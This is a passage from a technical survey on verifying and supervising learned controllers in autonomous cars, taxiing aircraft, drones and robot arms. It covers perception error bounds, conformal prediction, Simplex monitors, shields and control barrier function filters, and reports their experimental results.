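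They also warn that the share is not the probability that the car is safe, because they sampled positions and road types evenly, and a car in real driving does not encounter them equally often.

Contracts can help define an operational design domain. Mitra and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with a wide range of conditions and narrows it until a contract satisfies both requirements. Researchers used it to find the light levels and sun angles in which an automated landing system is safe. Another method, tried on the taxiing aircraft, works backwards from the safety requirement to find the weakest condition on the network's successive outputs that would guarantee safety. Developers can then use that condition as a requirement when they train the network.

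A contract has to cover rare errors as well as typical ones. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured a taxiing network's errors on simulated runway images and chose bounds that covered a given share of them. They then calculated whether the worst sequence of errors within those bounds could push an aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds. For an aircraft starting on the centre line, they proved the controller safe with bounds covering up to 99.68% of the errors, but it was unsafe with bounds covering 99.7%. Other steering gains made the aircraft safe at 99.7%, so engineers can sometimes make up for poor perception by changing the controller. The proof gives no guarantee for errors outside the bounds.

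### Correcting estimates while driving

A contract gives the possible estimates for a known true state. On the road the situation is the reverse, since the car has an estimate but does not know its true state. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract backwards. For an estimate y, they take the set of all states that could have produced it:

M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which y is in M(x)

The car then acts as though it were in the most dangerous of these states. In the braking example, a reported distance of 38.5 m could come from any true distance of 35.0 m or more, so the car uses 35.0 m and brakes. Miao and colleagues proved that this preserves the invariant if the network conforms to the contract and any action that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one.

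Miao and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a car that followed another vehicle and kept to its lane. Two networks, YOLO and LaneNet, supplied the estimates. Because nobody had an exact contract for these networks, the researchers trained a third, a Bayesian neural network, to produce the set of possible states. Its weights are random, so repeated queries give a spread of answers. They trained it on 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates from three hours of simulated driving.

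The tests combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but with the networks' own estimates it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. In the other 45, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73%) safe. In these scenarios, the car took on average 2.8% longer to finish than with perfect perception.

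In each of the 12 remaining failures, the true state was outside the set that the third network produced at some point. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The theorem is correct, but its conformance assumption was false. Miao and colleagues also chose five of the six weather types because they were extreme, so 73% is not an estimate for ordinary driving.

### Tables of perception errors

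A contract treats all errors within its bounds alike, however often they occur. If engineers know how often each error occurs, they can calculate a probability of failure instead. They measure these frequencies by testing the perception network on labelled images and recording the results in a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gave each estimate for each true state.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, did this for TaxiNet. They divided the aircraft's distance from the centre line into five bands and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. The aircraft fails if it strays more than 8 m from the line or points more than 35 degrees away from it. They then built a probabilistic model:

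1. For each true state s, they divided the count for each estimate y by the total for s. The result, α(s, y), is the estimated probability that TaxiNet outputs y in state s.
2. For each estimate, they worked out the controller's action and the state that follows.
3. They added up the probabilities of all the estimates that lead from s to the same next state s′. This gives the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step.
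4. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculated the probability of failure within a given number of steps.

PRISM never analyses TaxiNet itself, so the method works for a network of any size.

The table depends heavily on the light. TaxiNet put the heading in the right band for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. When the aircraft was on the line and pointing along it, TaxiNet classified 964 bright images correctly and misclassified 44 as showing an aircraft on the line but turned to one side. For dark images, the numbers were 499 and 621, so that mistake was more common than the right answer.

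Watson and colleagues therefore made a separate table for each kind of light. They calculated the highest probability of failure over two 20-step periods, for three starting conditions that each held with at least 90% probability. For comparison, they used one table that pooled all the images.

| Light in the two periods | Start on the line, pointing along it | Start within 4.8 m of the line | Start at the far right |
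|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| Pooled | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

From an aligned start, the pooled figure is ten times the figure for bright light and little more than half the figure for darkness. The pooled figure would be correct only if the light changed at random from one step to the next, with each lighting condition as likely as its share of the images in the dataset.

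In the same study, Watson and colleagues also bounded the risk over longer trips. They found a condition on the aircraft's probable position that keeps the risk in one bright period at or below 1%, and that still holds at the start of the next period if the aircraft has not failed. The condition works like an invariant, but for probabilities. After k bright periods, the risk is at most 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 63% for 100 periods. For any mixture of bright and dark periods, the bound is 1 − 0.694ᵏ, which is 84% for five periods. The true risk may be lower than these bounds.

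The method assumes that the probability of each error depends only on the present state and the light, so it treats all positions within a band 3.2 m wide as the same. Glare that misleads TaxiNet for several steps in a row also breaks the assumption, because the model draws a new error at every step. Watson and colleagues advise taking their probabilities "with a grain of salt", since the model is a coarse version of the real system.

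The counts are also uncertain. A zero in the table means no test image produced that error, but PRISM treats the error as impossible. Mitra and colleagues note that an earlier analysis of TaxiNet dealt with this by calculating confidence intervals for the probabilities as well as single values.

### Image generators inside the proof

The third kind of stand-in replaces only the camera. A neural network g learns to draw the image that the camera would record in a given state. The verifier can then analyse the generator, the perception network, the controller and the vehicle model as one closed loop:

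x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(g(x(t), z)))

Here π includes the perception network, and z is a set of extra inputs that account for differences between images from the same state. The verifier proves that the system is safe for every image that g can generate as z varies within fixed limits. The assumption is that the generated images include the real ones, or at least have the same effect on the controller.

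The first image generator for aircraft taxiing was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that another network can't distinguish from real ones. It took two random numbers as extra inputs. A proof can cover the whole range of these numbers, but they have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which weather or lighting conditions the proof covers.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replaced them with physical quantities such as lighting. In their world model, the vehicle's state determines the geometry of the image, and the physical quantities change its appearance. They also used only operations that verifiers can bound well. For an emergency-braking system with colour images, their model had 29,000 parameters and scored 0.823 for structural similarity to images it had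 not trained on, where 1 is a perfect match. The earlier GAN had 3.86 million parameters and scored 0.489.

They also improved the verification procedure. The new procedure first simulates random cases to find collisions, then calculates reachable sets forwards, splits the difficult cases and works backwards from the unsafe states. They applied it to the same 10,000 emergency-braking cells used for CLIPPER. The earlier method in the table predates both.

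| Image generator and method | Proved safe | Unsafe | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN, new procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model, new procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Almost all the unresolved cells in the last row are ones the procedure had not yet reached. The large number of unsafe cells is little evidence about perception, because by the stopping-distance formula even full braking (7.9 m/s² in this model) could not stop the car in time from about 32% of the starting states.

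These proofs use images of only 32 × 32 pixels. The colour result also depends on replacing the benchmark's perception network with one that is easier to verify. The replacement has 98,000 parameters, while the original has 1.73 million and uses attention, the main operation in transformers. In ten GPU-hours, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with the small network and ten with the large one. However, the large network's distance estimates had an average error of 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for the small one. Engineers who choose a network because it is easy to verify may therefore get worse perception.

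Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the extra inputs, so that each state has exactly one image. They trained the generator to be most accurate in the parts of the image that affect the controller, and penalised it when the controller acted differently on the generated image than on the real one. On four simulated tasks, the calculated range of satisfaction margins was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

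A narrower range makes a proof easier, but the range is narrower partly because the generator leaves out variation found in real images. A generator with one image per state cannot represent the same stretch of road in both sunshine and rain. It also only approximates the camera it replaces. On the braking task, the car's simulated path with the generator differed from its path with the original images by an average of 4.45% of the range of each state variable, compared with 5.26% for the GAN. On the other three tasks, the difference was below 1%.

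In both studies, the "real" images came from a simulator. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that nothing formally relates their generator to the camera it replaces. Similarity scores are averages over test images, so a generator could score well without ever producing an image of the low sun that blinds the camera.

### Error bounds from calibration data

A contract needs a number, such as the 10% in the braking example. Conformal prediction is a way to get one from data, without knowing how the network works or what distribution its errors follow. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, give the basic rule. Engineers collect N errors from images that played no part in training and sort them from smallest to largest. For a confidence of 1 − α, the bound is the error in position

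⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and α = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest. If that error is 0.8 m, then a new error will be at most 0.8 m with a probability of at least 95%.

This is because a new error from the same process as the old ones is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, and in 95 of those places it is no larger than the bound. The argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent errors from one fixed distribution satisfy this.

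The 95% is an average over both the calibration data and the new error, so an unlucky set of calibration images can give a bound too small to cover 95% of new errors. High confidence also needs a lot of data. For 99.9%, engineers need at least 999 measured errors, and with exactly 999 the bound is the largest of them.

An error bound computed from calibration images may not hold under distribution shift, when the robot's images in operation come from a different distribution. Suppose 90% of the calibration images come from daytime and 10% from night. Errors are always below 0.8 m by day, but only half the time at night. Overall, 95% of errors are below 0.8 m (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50%), so 0.8 m is a correct 95% bound for this mixture. For a delivery robot that works only at night, the error will exceed this bound on half of the images. This problem can't be detected from the calibration data,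 which are the same whether the robot later works by day or by night.

Separate bounds for day and night would solve this problem, as separate tables did for TaxiNet. But engineers can set separate bounds only for conditions they have thought of and have data about. Mitra and colleagues note that labelled data are easy to get in simulation and expensive to collect in the real world, so engineers will be tempted to calibrate on simulated images. They suggest combining many simulated images with a few real ones.

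### From frames to journeys

A small error rate per image can mean many errors per journey. Suppose that engineers test a contract on 1,000 independent images, or frames, and find no violations. If the true violation rate were p, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so the engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.3% per frame. But a car processing 10 frames a second processes 36,000 an hour, so a rate of 0.3% would mean about 108 violations an hour.

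A violation means that the estimate was outside the contract, so the proof gives no guarantee for that moment, but it does not necessarily cause a crash. The same arithmetic applies to the taxiing aircraft that Lin and colleagues proved safe with bounds covering 99.68% of observed errors. If its camera took 10 images a second and each independently had a 0.32% chance of an error outside the bounds, the chance of at least one such error in the 20 seconds covered by the proof would be about 47%.

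To show with the same confidence that violations happen at most once an hour, engineers would need about 108,000 independent frames without one. Three hours of video contain that many frames, but successive frames are not independent. In the tenth of a second between frames, a car at 20 m/s moves 2 m, and the sun, the road surface and the lorry ahead look almost the same. If the scene changes substantially only every ten seconds, 1,000 successive frames contain about ten independent situations. Ten situations without a violation show only that the violation rate is below about 26%.

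Dependence also makes the errors more dangerous. If violations were independent and occurred in 0.3% of frames, three in a row would happen about once in 1,000 hours, and software could remove almost all of them by waiting for several frames to agree. But low sun can blind a camera for many frames in a row, and waiting does not help then. In the track-test collision, Apollo missed the dummy pedestrian for at least a second. If failures were independent, ten in a row at 0.3% each would have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻²⁶.

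A longer lapse in perception can make the braking car hit the obstacle faster. In the earlier example, one bad frame made the car coast for a tenth of a second and hit the obstacle at 4 m/s. Ten in a row would make it coast for a full second and hit the obstacle at about 15 m/s. The error rate does not capture this difference, because an hour with 108 scattered bad frames has the same rate as an hour with one lapse of almost 11 seconds.

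Proofs based on contracts or image generators hold for any sequence of errors within the bounds, so they do not require errors to be independent. The probabilistic tables need an assumption of this kind, as does any test that counts video frames as separate pieces of evidence. Mitra and colleagues list the treatment of successive images as an open problem, since many methods consider each frame on its own.

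One way to extend conformal prediction to a whole run is to divide the permitted failure probability, α, equally among the run's T frames, giving each frame α/T. This works even if the errors are dependent, because the chance that at least one bound fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances. But it needs a lot of data. A 20-second run at 10 frames a second has 200 frames, so for 95% confidence over the run, each frame can have a failure probability of only 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs.

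They can also treat each run as a single data point and record only its largest error. The frames within a run may then depend on one another in any way, as long as the runs themselves are exchangeable. With 19 runs, the largest error in any of them has at least a 95% chance of bounding the error in every frame of the next run. But one bad moment, such as a blurred image in a fast bend, sets the bound for the entire run, and the reachable sets may become too large to prove anything.

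Geng, Waite and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the bound depend on the vehicle's state, since a camera image may blur at high speed and a lidar beam may reflect only at certain angles. A search algorithm divides the states into regions and gives each region its own bound. The bounds still hold with the chosen confidence over the whole run. They add these bounds to a reachable-set calculation. The resulting sets were much smaller than with bounds that varied only over time, both on a simulated car that drives up a hill using camera images and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar.

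The confidence level still limits what such a proof can guarantee. Mitra and colleagues cite a method based on conformal prediction that guaranteed the safety of a simulated racing car with noisy lidar with a probability of 75%. At 95%, the bounds may fail in one run out of 20. To reduce the failure rate to one in 100,000, engineers who calibrate on whole runs would need at least 99,999 of them, all from the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. Road testing that counts whole journeys has the same problem.

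## Supervising a learned policy while it runs

Verifiers can't yet handle driving networks with billions of parameters, and a proof about a smaller network no longer applies after engineers retrain it. Engineers can instead write a proof only for a safety filter, a small program between the network and the brakes, steering or motors. The filter checks each action and replaces any that it cannot show to be safe.

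For the braking car, the braking rule is enough to make a filter. The filter reads d, v and the network's output. If d is below the threshold and the output is weaker than braking at 6 m/s², the filter substitutes braking at 6 m/s². For any network, this restores the premise that was lost when the network replaced the hand-written rule. In the earlier example, where one cycle of coasting led to a collision at 4 m/s, the filter would make the car brake immediately and stop 67 cm short.

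The proof still relies on its earlier assumptions about the car and its surroundings, and it now also assumes that the filter runs in every cycle and that nothing can bypass it.

### Simplex and its fallback controller

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered an early design of this kind, called Simplex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant to let engineers test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while the system was running. It consists of a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple fallback controller with proved properties, and a monitor that switches between them. A learned policy can serve as the high-performance controller.

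The fallback controller doesn't have to do the same job as the policy. Zheng and colleagues call this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. For example, a delivery van's fallback might only be able to stop the van in its lane.

Engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system. The monitor must switch before the system leaves R, the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep it safe. For the braking car, R contains the states with d ≥ v²/(2b), and the monitor uses the threshold to check whether one more cycle under the network could take the car outside R. For more complicated vehicles, the monitor can calculate reachable sets as it runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation, which is to prepare algebraic conditions in advance that cover only the next control period. The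 monitor switches earlier than it needs to if engineers underestimate R, and may switch too late if they overestimate it.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, prove that such a system always outputs a safe action under three assumptions:

- Every action that passes the monitor's check is safe.
- The system starts in a state where the fallback has a safe action, and each such action leads to another state where it has one.
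- The system stays within the conditions that the safety software was designed for.

The proof takes only a few lines because every action either passed the check or came from the fallback. Nearly all the difficulty is in making the proof's assumptions true.

A monitor that gets its distances from the same perception network as the policy will miss the policy's mistakes when that network is wrong. Perception Simplex, an earlier design from the same group, therefore gives the monitor its own obstacle detector, a conventional algorithm that uses lidar data. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + c, where k and c depend on the sensor and the settings. If k is 0.01 and c is 0.1 m, for example, the algorithm detects any obstacle at least 0.5 m tall within 40 m. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in 40 m from 21.9 m/s, so its speed limit is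 slightly lower than that to allow for delays. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away.

Bansal and colleagues tested this design in the CARLA simulator with TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving network. They imitated a missed obstacle by replaying the commands the network had given on an empty road. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs with the network alone and in none with Perception Simplex. When the obstacle was in the next lane, close to the car's own, the car never crashed in either setup, but Perception Simplex stopped it unnecessarily in nine of ten runs.

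The researchers reduced this excess caution by giving the monitor the network's estimate of the lane markings. The car then only releases the throttle for an obstacle in the next lane, and it completed seven runs out of ten. They prove that this preserves the original guarantee if the obstacle detector is the only part of the network that fails. However, the network estimates both obstacles and lane markings from the same sensor data, so glare could spoil both estimates at once. An obstacle in the car's own lane could then appear to be in the next one, and the car would not brake. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that when both estimates fail, the risk is higher than with Perception Simplex, but argue that a car that misjudges the lane markings is in danger anyway because it may drift into oncoming traffic.

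Separate software is not enough to make two channels independent. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) notes that engineers also have to examine the sensors, power supplies, processors, memory and timing that the channels share.

### Shields from temporal logic

In Simplex, a person has to work out R. If the system has a finite number of states, an algorithm can instead compute R from a temporal-logic formula, and the resulting filter is called a shield.

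Suppose a car moves along a row of cells towards a wall, with d free cells ahead of it. In each step it can raise its speed by one, keep it or lower it by one, and it then moves that many cells. The formula is "always no crash". The algorithm starts with every state in which the car has not crashed and removes the hopeless ones in rounds:

1. A car with speed 2 and no free cells crashes even if it slows to speed 1, so the algorithm removes this state. It also removes speed 3 with no free cells or one.
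2. A car with speed 3 and two free cells can slow to speed 2, but this takes it to a state that the algorithm has just removed. The algorithm removes this state too.
3. A car with speed 3 and three free cells can slow down and stop in time, so it stays. Nothing else needs to go at speeds up to 3, and the algorithm stops.

The remaining states form an invariant, a version of the condition that the car still has room to stop. A person had to think of this condition for the braking proof, but here the algorithm found it. While the car drives, the shield blocks every action that leads out of the remaining states.

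If the model includes pedestrians or other cars, the algorithm keeps a state only if the car has an action that works whatever they do next. If the model lets a pedestrian appear anywhere at any moment, the algorithm may remove every state in which the car is moving. Realistic models are also large. A vehicle with 12 state variables, each with 100 possible values, has 10²⁴ states.

A shield can enforce only formulas that a finite run can refute. It can block an action that would cause a crash, but no single action violates "eventually reach the goal". If the formula sets a deadline, such as "reach the goal within 100 steps", the shield can block any action that would make meeting the deadline impossible to guarantee.

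In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues used shields in reinforcement learning. A shield can either give the policy a list of permitted actions or correct the action it chooses. Either way, even an untrained policy satisfies the formula, provided the model covers everything the policy's environment can do.

### Control barrier functions

Shields and Simplex monitors usually leave the policy alone until the last safe moment. A control barrier function filter can start to correct it earlier and more gently. It uses a function h that is zero or above in safe states, like the barrier certificates in offline proofs. Instead of proving that the policy keeps h above zero, the filter imposes a limit on how fast h may fall:

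dh/dt ≥ −αh

The designer chooses the positive constant α. h may fall quickly when it is large, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero. The condition implies that h is at least h(0)e^(−αt) at time t, so it never becomes negative.

For the braking car, h is the spare room, d − v²/(2b). The distance shrinks at the rate v. If the car's acceleration is a, the stopping distance changes at the rate va/b. Therefore

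dh/dt = −v − va/b

Substituting this into the condition and solving for a gives the highest permitted acceleration:

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

If d = 40 m, v = 20 m/s, b = 6 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the spare room is 40 − 33.3 = 6.7 m. The limit is then 6 × (0.333 − 1) = −4 m/s², so the car must brake at 4 m/s² or harder. The filter leaves a network output of −5 m/s² unchanged, but if the network lets the car coast, the filter changes the output to −4 m/s², the closest permitted value.

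The braking rule would let the car accelerate in this state, since 40 m is beyond its threshold of 36.0 m. The difference comes from α. At 20 m/s, the filter forbids any acceleration within 53.3 m of the obstacle when α = 1, but only within 35.3 m when α = 10. Increasing α makes the car brake later and harder.

The mathematics also assumes that the filter can adjust the acceleration continuously, while a real controller holds each action until the next cycle. With α = 10, the filter permits an acceleration of 2 m/s² when the car is exactly 36 m from the obstacle. If the car holds that acceleration for a tenth of a second, it is 33.990 m away and needs 34.003 m to stop. The spare room is now −1.3 cm, although the car met the condition at the start of the cycle. Engineers can prevent this with a small extra margin or with a condition that covers the whole cycle, as the braking rule does.

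A robot arm or a drone has several motors, so its filter looks for the action u closest to the policy's action:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

For most machines the condition is linear in u, and a computer can solve the problem in a few milliseconds or less.

The braking car can always obey its filter, because the limit is never below −b while h is at least zero. Other machines may have no action that satisfies the condition. Bhave and Khound (2026) point out in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* that a standard way of designing h for aircraft and similar vehicles does not ensure that the motors are strong enough to satisfy the condition. With several obstacles, a machine may have an action that satisfies the condition for each one separately but none that satisfies it for all of them at once.

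The filter also depends on accurate inputs. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the filter still calculates 6.7 m of spare room at 40 m, when the car is actually 10 m short. If the distance estimate is 10% too high, a reading of 40 m means a true distance of 36.4 m, and the filter requires braking at 4 m/s² when it should require 5.1. Designers can use a lower b and allow for bounded perception errors, but neither helps if the perception system misses the obstacle completely.

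### Checking that the vehicle can still stop

A car in traffic has more options than braking in a straight line, and the space it has for them changes constantly. Matthias Althoff and John Dolan described a method in 2014 that repeats the safety check for each new situation, and Christian Pek, Althoff and colleagues developed it for city traffic in 2020. In each cycle:

1. A planner, which may be a neural network, proposes a path for the next few seconds.
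2. The verifier calculates every place that other road users could reach, given limits on their acceleration and the traffic rules they have to follow.
3. It looks for a manoeuvre that starts after the first part of the proposed path, brings the car to a safe stop and avoids all of those places.
4. If it finds one, the car drives the first part of the path and stores the manoeuvre. If it does not, the car carries out the manoeuvre stored in the previous cycle.

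By induction, a car that starts with a verified manoeuvre always has one. A failed search therefore makes the car stop unnecessarily but not act unsafely.

Pek and colleagues tested the method on critical situations recorded in real city traffic. The verified car followed only safe paths, even with a planner that ignored all other road users. They prove that the car does not cause an accident as long as everyone else obeys the rules, so the guarantee depends on other people's behaviour, much like that of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. When the software detects that someone has broken a rule, it can drop the assumption that this person will follow it. Later predictions then become more cautious, but the change may come too late for the current one.

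The predicted areas also grow quickly. A pedestrian who may walk at up to 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 6 m after three seconds, so a car near a crowd may have to drive very slowly.

Stopping can be dangerous. Suppose the filter brakes at 6 m/s² for a false alarm at 20 m/s, and a driver 10 m behind takes a second to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first while going 6 m/s faster. The driver behind may be legally at fault, but a filter that brakes unnecessarily will cause more such crashes. The nine unnecessary stops in the test of Perception Simplex did no harm because there was no traffic. Designers can reduce false alarms, as Bansal and colleagues did with lane markings. They can also include the cars behind in the calculation, but this makes it more likely that no safe action exists.

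### Checking that the model still fits

All of these filters rely on a vehicle model. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, checks during operation whether the system still behaves like the model in its safety proof. It uses the KeYmaera model to derive a formula that links one measured state to the next. A machine-checked proof shows that if every pair of successive measurements satisfies the formula, the safety theorem applies to what the system has done so far.

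In the braking model, a car that brakes for a tenth of a second must lose at least 0.6 m/s. On the wet road it loses only 0.4 m/s, and the monitor raises an alarm, although by then the car may be too close to stop. ModelPlex can also produce a monitor that predicts one cycle ahead and allows for disturbances up to a fixed size, which gives the fallback time to act. But the designer has to choose that size in advance.

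Such a monitor can detect some perception errors too. At a constant 20 m/s, the true distance shrinks by 2 m per cycle. If the estimate is always 10% too high, it shrinks by 2.2 m, which is inconsistent with the model. But if the estimate is always 3 m too high, it still shrinks by 2 m, and the monitor does not detect the error.

In 2018 Nathan Fulton and Platzer combined these monitors with reinforcement learning. While the observations match the model, their learner may take only actions covered by the safety proof, and they prove that it is safe both during and after training if the model is accurate. Once the observations stop matching, the guarantee no longer holds, and the learner may try other actions because the proof is no longer a reason to prefer the ones it covers. On ice, for example, a rule of always braking fully may be wrong. Fulton and Platzer also proposed using the size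 of the mismatch as a penalty, so that the learner tries to return to conditions that the model covers.

### Filters on robot arms

A filter needs only the policy's output, so it can supervise a vision-language-action model of any size. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called AEGIS. A vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way, a detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras measure its surface. The software encloses the object and the robot's hand in separate ellipsoids, and a control barrier function keeps the ellipsoids apart.

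Hu and colleagues proved that the hand will not hit the obstacle if the system picks the right object and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. They tested AEGIS with the model π0.5 in 1,600 simulated episodes. When the robot could use its full range of movements, AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot knocked things over and blocked its own way less often.

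The theorem would give 100% if its assumptions were true. Hu and colleagues blame the remaining collisions mainly on misidentified or badly located obstacles, and on ellipsoids that are too small. The software discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the centre, which removes stray readings but can also cut off part of the object. Some collisions involve the rest of the arm, which the theorem does not cover.

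In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) extended the filter to the wrist and forearm and made it follow moving objects. In simulations with a stationary hazard and five kinds of hazard motion, the robot disturbed the hazard by more than a millimetre in 65.6% of episodes without a filter, 35.7% with AEGIS and 27.3% with the new filter. The new filter corrected about a quarter of all control steps, and task success hardly changed (62.9% without it and 61.4% with it). In physical tests, a small arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 episodes without the filter and 3 of 16 with it.

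Better perception would prevent only some of the remaining collisions. In one of the six conditions, the collision rate was 22.4% when the filter used its own perception and 18.4% when it was given the hazard's exact shape and motion. Several other assumptions are false in practice. The filter holds each command for a twentieth of a second, only approximates how the forearm moves, ignores the hazard's speed and does not cover the elbow. If no action satisfies its conditions, it carries out the policy's original action, leaving the robot unprotected when the danger may be greatest. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee, and suggests adding a safe fallback.

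### When the filter confuses the policy

A filter that prevents collisions can also keep a robot from completing its task. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, placed an obstacle directly in the path of a real robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. Without a filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every run. A filter like AEGIS prevented this in all 240 runs, but the success rate of the π0.5 policy fell to 5% on both tasks.

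The filter had pushed the arm into positions that did not occur in the training demonstrations, and the policy did not know how to continue. This is a distribution shift that the filter itself causes. Huang and colleagues responded by changing the demonstrations while keeping their number the same. In one set, people performed the task along varied paths with nothing in the way. In another, they went round obstacles in several ways. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the robot completed its task:

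| Model and task | No filter, ordinary demonstrations | Filter, ordinary demonstrations | Filter, varied paths | Filter, avoiding obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Every successful run without a filter involved a collision. Even with the new demonstrations, the policies still needed the filter. When Huang and colleagues removed it from π0.5 on the sponge task, the policy trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones. For the policy trained to avoid obstacles, the figures were 65% and 35%.

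Reinforcement learning can deal with the same problem by including the filter in training. In 2024, Federico Pizarro Bejarano, Lukas Brunke and Angela Schoellig compared this with adding the filter only after training, using a small drone in simulation and in flight. Policies trained with the filter learned to account for its corrections and performed better. But such a policy may come to depend on the filter, because it never encounters the crashes the filter prevents. A penalty for each correction can encourage the policy to choose safe actions by itself.

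Even a well-trained policy can get stuck, because the closest safe action isn't always a useful one. If an obstacle blocks the direct path, the filter may hold the robot at the obstacle's edge while the policy keeps commanding it forward. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps the safety condition but also favours actions that lead round the obstacle and back to the task. Another kind of filter only slows the arm along its planned path. Huang and colleagues note that this keeps the robot in familiar positions but cannot get it past an obstacle on that path.

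A filter can also prevent the robot from doing its task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter that switched abruptly between the policy and a safe controller kept a robot from spilling the contents of a bag, but also from lifting the bag. The paper proposes a smoother barrier function that corrects the policy earlier and by smaller amounts.

### Learned barrier functions

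Nobody has a formula for h when the danger is a spilled bag, and a good one is hard to find even for a drone. Researchers therefore train a neural network to act as h, as they do for offline certificates, and the network then needs its own proof.

Bhave and Khound trained such a function for three simulated vehicles: a simple moving point, an aircraft in two dimensions and a quadrotor with 12 state variables. They labelled a state as safe if the vehicle could brake from it without hitting an obstacle. The function describes the vehicle's state relative to a single obstacle. They prove that if it meets the barrier conditions for one obstacle, it meets them for every obstacle on any map, so engineers would not need to retrain it for each new map.

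The theorem requires the relative description to contain enough information. An aircraft approaching an obstacle from below can slow down only by cutting its thrust and letting gravity act, while one approaching from above can use its motors. Bhave and Khound trained one function without the direction of approach as an input. Of 65 fast approaches from below in which braking could have prevented a collision, 16 ended in one, compared with 5 for a function that had the direction as an input.

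They have not proved that their trained functions meet the conditions everywhere. A verifier confirmed the main condition in 99.6% of small, randomly chosen regions for the moving point and 97.2% for the aircraft. For the quadrotor, they checked only individual states, and at least 99.9% of those away from hovering passed. A filter could still fail where the check did not pass, and a vehicle may spend more time there than a random sample suggests.

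The filter also had help from an extra check that simulated each action before the quadrotor carried it out. One version looked a single step ahead, and a longer one added 26 steps of braking, much like the stored stopping manoeuvres for cars. If an action failed the check, the software tried more cautious ones and finally braked. Bhave and Khound tested the parts separately, with the quadrotor starting at rest:

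| Learned barrier | Extra check | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| yes | one step | 0 of 576 |
| yes | one step and braking | 0 of 576 |
| yes | none | 5 of 576 |
| no | one step | 23 of 288 |
| no | one step and braking | 10 of 288 |

Both parts contributed, but nobody has proved anything about the extra check. Even with both, h sometimes fell below zero between control steps, as it did for the braking car with α = 10, and a few runs entered the 40 cm margin around an obstacle. A hand-written barrier with suitable settings was just as safe on the quadrotor, but the learned one correctly classified more fast-moving states as safe. It still rejected about half of the fast-moving states from which braking would have worked.

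### NVIDIA's arbitration layer

Carmakers' suppliers now offer designs that resemble Simplex. 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on a September 2026 conference, describes a talk by Matt Cragun of NVIDIA. In NVIDIA's design, a "classical stack" of conventional driving software and a "reasoning stack" built on the company's Alpamayo models each produce a path for the car. An arbitration layer evaluates both paths in real time and selects one. The newest of these models, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, and engineers compress it to about 2 billion for use in a car.

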